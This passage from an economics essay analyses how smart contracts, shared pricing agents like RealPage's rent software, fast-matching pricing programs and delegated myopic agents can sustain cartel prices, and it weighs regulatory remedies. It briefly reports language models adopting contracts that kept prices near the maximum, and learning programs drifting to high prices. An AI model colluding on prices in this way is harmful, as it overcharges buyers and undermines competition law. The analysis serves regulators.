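His cartels are invented scenarios, so they show what the technology permits but are little evidence of how often firms will use it. Two findings give indirect reason to take the possibility seriously. Austria's legal cartels, which could rely on the courts, wrote fines into their contracts far more often than Finland's. And when Tewolde and colleagues let language models propose and vote on contracts, the models adopted ones that kept two sellers' prices close to the maximum.

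Cong and He (2018), in *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts*, model a different effect, which comes from the information a blockchain spreads. Two established sellers see their own customers but not each other's prices. On some days no buyers come, so a seller with no customers can't tell whether business was slow or its rival undercut it, and price wars break out by mistake. The computers that keep a blockchain have to see some of the transactions to verify them. If the sellers run those computers, they learn whether any buyers came and can tell a slow day from undercutting.

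A shared record can make collusion possible for the two sellers who share 100. Suppose buyers come on half of all days and a price war, once begun, lasts for ever. If neither seller can see whether buyers came, each must start a war after any day when it gets no customers. Undercutting is then worth 50, because a war always follows, and holding the price is worth 25/(1 − δ/2), which is less than 50 for any δ below 1. The sellers therefore can't collude, however patient they are. With a shared record, a war starts only after a day when buyers came and one seller got none of them, and the sellers can collude if δ is at least 2/3.

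The same technology can make a market more competitive. In Cong and He's model, buyers don't know whether to trust a new seller. The seller can use a smart contract to promise an automatic refund if it fails to deliver, which a dishonest seller couldn't afford to offer. Prices can be higher or lower than without the blockchain. Cong and He suggest that regulators separate the firms that keep the records from the firms that trade, so that sellers don't get the information.

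That remedy does nothing about deposits. A shared record helps only sellers that can threaten a future price war, so it doesn't help two sellers with a δ of 0, but a deposit that the program pays out every evening still binds them.

Nobody can order a blockchain to stop running a cartel's contract, but the law can hold the data feed's operator or the sellers' owners responsible. A platform can also limit the agents it hosts to approved types of smart contract, such as escrow for a single sale. This would burden agents with unusual but harmless deals, especially in countries whose courts don't recognise each other's judgments, where Schrepel and Buterin see the strongest case for enforcement by code. Schrepel also considers broader controls, such as a regulator's computer inside the network or fines for the developers who maintain it, but thinks they would either fail or damage what makes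 the technology useful.

### One agent for rival sellers

Sellers can collude without a contract with each other by hiring the same agent. In *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1985), each firm chooses its own marketing agent, its price and how it pays the agent. In one equilibrium, the firms all pick the same agent, pay it by commission and set the price that a cartel would set, without any agreement among themselves. Bernheim and Whinston describe this as an indirect way for competitors to "sell out" to a single party.

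In a simpler arrangement, one agent buys the right to set both sellers' prices. Take the market in which each seller has no costs and sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r its rival's. Competing sellers charge 4 and earn 32 each, while a monopolist would charge 6 for both goods and earn 36 on each. Suppose the agent offers each seller a fixed 35 a day for the right to set its price and keep its revenue, provided that both accept. The agent charges 6 for both goods, takes in 72 and keeps 2. A seller that refuses goes back to competing and earns 32, so both accept even if they care only about today.

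The agent could be a person, a sales office or a program. RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, became the test case. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ Settles RealPage Case* (2025), the US Justice Department alleged that the software set rents using confidential information that landlords had shared, in breach of the Sherman Act. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that the department also objected to features that limited rent cuts and to meetings where rival property managers shared sensitive information. Three large landlords that used the software also settled, according to Weld's *RealPage, Greystar, Other Landlords Agree to Settlement in DOJ Antitrust Lawsuit*.

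RealPage and the department proposed a settlement in November 2025, subject to a court's approval. Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* explains that it sets separate limits on the data the software uses when it recommends a rent and on the data RealPage uses to train it. The main terms were:

- The software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train some of its models only on data at least a year old, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*.
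- Landlords have to switch on automatic acceptance of recommended rents themselves.
- RealPage ends the market surveys that it used to collect landlords' data, as ProPublica reports.
- A court-appointed monitor checks compliance, and RealPage helps the government's case against property managers, according to the Justice Department.

RealPage admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement, and lawsuits by state attorneys general and a class of private plaintiffs were still under way at the time. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said the settlement gave "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing".

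Whether the critic is right depends on why shared software raises prices. Limits on data should help if the software raises prices by showing each landlord what the others are doing, since hiding the rival's prices lowered prices in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues. The limits may do little if prices rise because one program chooses for everybody. In the example with the fixed fee, the agent needs only the demand formula, which it could estimate from public prices and its clients' own sales. Even when a vendor runs a separate copy for each client, identical copies of some learning programs drift to high prices on their own, as the experiments with bandit algorithms showed.

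New York and California passed laws on shared pricing software in October 2025. New York's took effect that December and covers housing. It treats a landlord as party to an illegal agreement if the landlord knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the advice of software that pools data from several landlords. California's took effect in January 2026 and covers every industry. It forbids using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and pressing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. It also makes lawsuits easier to start by no longer requiring plaintiffs to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

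New York's approach fits Bernheim and Whinston's model better than California's does. Firms in their model choose the agent independently, so there may be no agreement for California's main rule to prohibit unless a court infers one from all the firms having signed up. A strict rule burdens small landlords, who may have no other way to estimate demand or fill empty flats.

A middle course is to allow shared software as long as it advises each client as if it had no other clients. An auditor could test this. In the example, the best advice to seller A is to charge 4 when the rival charges 4, whether or not the rival uses the same software. If the recommendation rises towards 6 once the rival signs up, the software is advising the two sellers jointly. A vendor that takes a share of all its clients' revenue has a reason to allow this.

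The mediator that shares data for two agents is also a common agent, so a ban on any service that acts for both sides would remove it. To avoid this, the ban would have to apply only where the clients compete for the same customers.

### Pricing programs that commit their owners

Sellers can use the pricing program as the commitment. Suppose both sellers in the 100-a-day market advertise the monopoly price and promise to match any lower one. If A cuts its price by a cent, B's price falls by a cent too, and A keeps half of a slightly smaller profit. Kalai and colleagues cite work from 1986 showing that such promises can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller whatever the others do. Because the match is immediate, this holds at any δ. The promise is a weaker deterrent when buyers have to claim the lower price themselves. If half of B's customers go to A instead of asking B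 for a match, A earns almost 75 by cutting its price.

A program makes the match automatic. Consider the market with demand 12 − 2p + r again, and suppose one seller sets its price each morning while the other uses a program that responds within minutes. The slow seller knows that the program will respond, so it takes the response into account when it chooses:

| Arrangement | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
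|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same moment | 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Program picks the most profitable reply | 4.29 | 4.07 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Program always matches | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

In the second row, the slow seller charges more because it expects the program to follow part of the way up, with no threat or attempt to collude. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay (2023) found a similar pattern among online retailers of allergy medicine, where those that changed prices most often also charged the least. In their model, simple pricing algorithms raise prices even though firms compete in the ordinary sense.

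The outcome in the third row depends on a commitment. Once the slow seller has posted 6, the fast seller could earn 40.5 by charging 4.5. An agent with δ of 0 that chose its price afresh would do so, but a program that can only match won't. Even an owner who cares only about today gains by installing the program, because the slow seller posts its high price the same day. The slow seller will do that only if it believes the owner won't change the program at noon.

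In Bruno Salcedo's 2015 model of pricing algorithms, firms do not have to rely on belief, because each firm's program stays fixed for a while and rivals can work out what it does. Each firm can also revise its program from time to time. Salcedo argues that under these conditions firms end up with profits close to a monopolist's. The result depends heavily on the assumption that rivals can decode a program. They could infer a short matching rule from a few price changes, but they could not be as certain about a language model with billions of parameters.

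An authority could require firms to keep their pricing programs secret and free to change at any time, which would make them useless as promises. Secrecy alone would not work if rivals could infer the rules by testing them. A platform can address the speed advantage more directly by making all price changes take effect together, say once an hour. Neither seller could then respond to the other's current price, and in the example both would charge 4 if they considered only that hour, though patient sellers could still retaliate an hour later.

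A ban on programs that respond to rivals' prices would go further, but it would also stop sellers from cutting prices to meet a competitor's discount. If the ban on readable programs applied to agents generally, the data agents would lose one of their easiest ways to cooperate. Without the ban, each could publish a short program that shares the agent's data only with a copy of the program, and they could cooperate even if they met only once.

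### Patient owners behind short-sighted agents

An owner can commit to a course of action through the way it pays its agent. Suppose each seller's owner publishes a contract that pays its agent a bonus of 1 for charging the monopoly price if the rival's agent has the same contract, and a bonus of 1 for charging cost if it doesn't. The agents have no stake in profit, so the bonus decides what they do. An owner that publishes a different contract faces a rival that charges cost, and so earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues describe a 1991 result by Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai that generalises this. When delegation is observable, owners can reach any non-random outcome that is better for both of them than some equilibrium of the game without agents in which neither owner randomises.

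The agents can be completely myopic, since each collects its bonus the same day. The owners don't need patience either, provided that they can see each other's contracts and can't change them secretly. If secret changes are possible, B's owner will publish the contract, privately tell its agent to undercut, and take nearly 100. Economists have disagreed about how much a hidden contract can achieve. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1985 argument that unobserved delegation can't really change the outcome, and a 1993 argument that it can change the outcome drastically under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

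Patient owners can keep prices high even when their contracts are hidden, because they can play the repeated game themselves. Suppose each owner forbids its myopic agent to charge less than the monopoly price and reviews the results once a month. If one owner lifts the restriction, its agent undercuts for a month and takes the whole profit of 100 a day. At the next review, the other owner replaces its own agent with an unrestricted one, and the price falls to cost for good. This is grim trigger played monthly instead of daily. An owner that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year has a monthly δ of about 0.992, far above the threshold of 1/2.

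An authority might try to slow the owners down by making them leave their agents alone for a fixed time after each change. At the same discount rate, the monopoly price survives as long as that time is no longer than:

| Number of sellers | Threshold for δ between reviews | Longest time between reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 7.3 years |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4.3 years |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.1 years |

The delay would have to be impractically long in the markets where collusion is easiest, because no firm could go seven years without correcting its pricing software.

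Short-horizon agents still make collusion harder, because their owners have to run it themselves. As people colluding have always had to, the owners must notice that a rival has changed its behavior, here through its agent, decide whether the change was deliberate, and settle on a common price without discussing it. Software that retaliates within seconds would remove much of that difficulty, but a myopic agent doesn't retaliate this way.

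This advantage disappears if the owner hands the monthly review to another program. A tool that adjusts an agent's price limits to raise the year's profit is a patient pricing agent, whatever the horizon of the agent it adjusts, though it acts less often than that agent. A restriction on horizons would therefore have to cover the software that trains, selects and adjusts pricing agents as well as the agents. A firm that simply keeps the version with the best quarterly profit is also selecting agents, though nobody there may intend to collude.

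An authority can't forbid owners to plan ahead, and it wouldn't want to, because owners who plan ahead are the ones who pay a myopic agent to maintain a machine or fine it for stripping an orchard. It could forbid particular instructions, such as a minimum price far above cost or an agent's bonus that depends on a rival's contract. It could also require firms to log every change to a pricing agent and the reason for it. If a firm removed a minimum price three days after a rival's discount and restored it when the rival's price went back up, that would be worth investigating.
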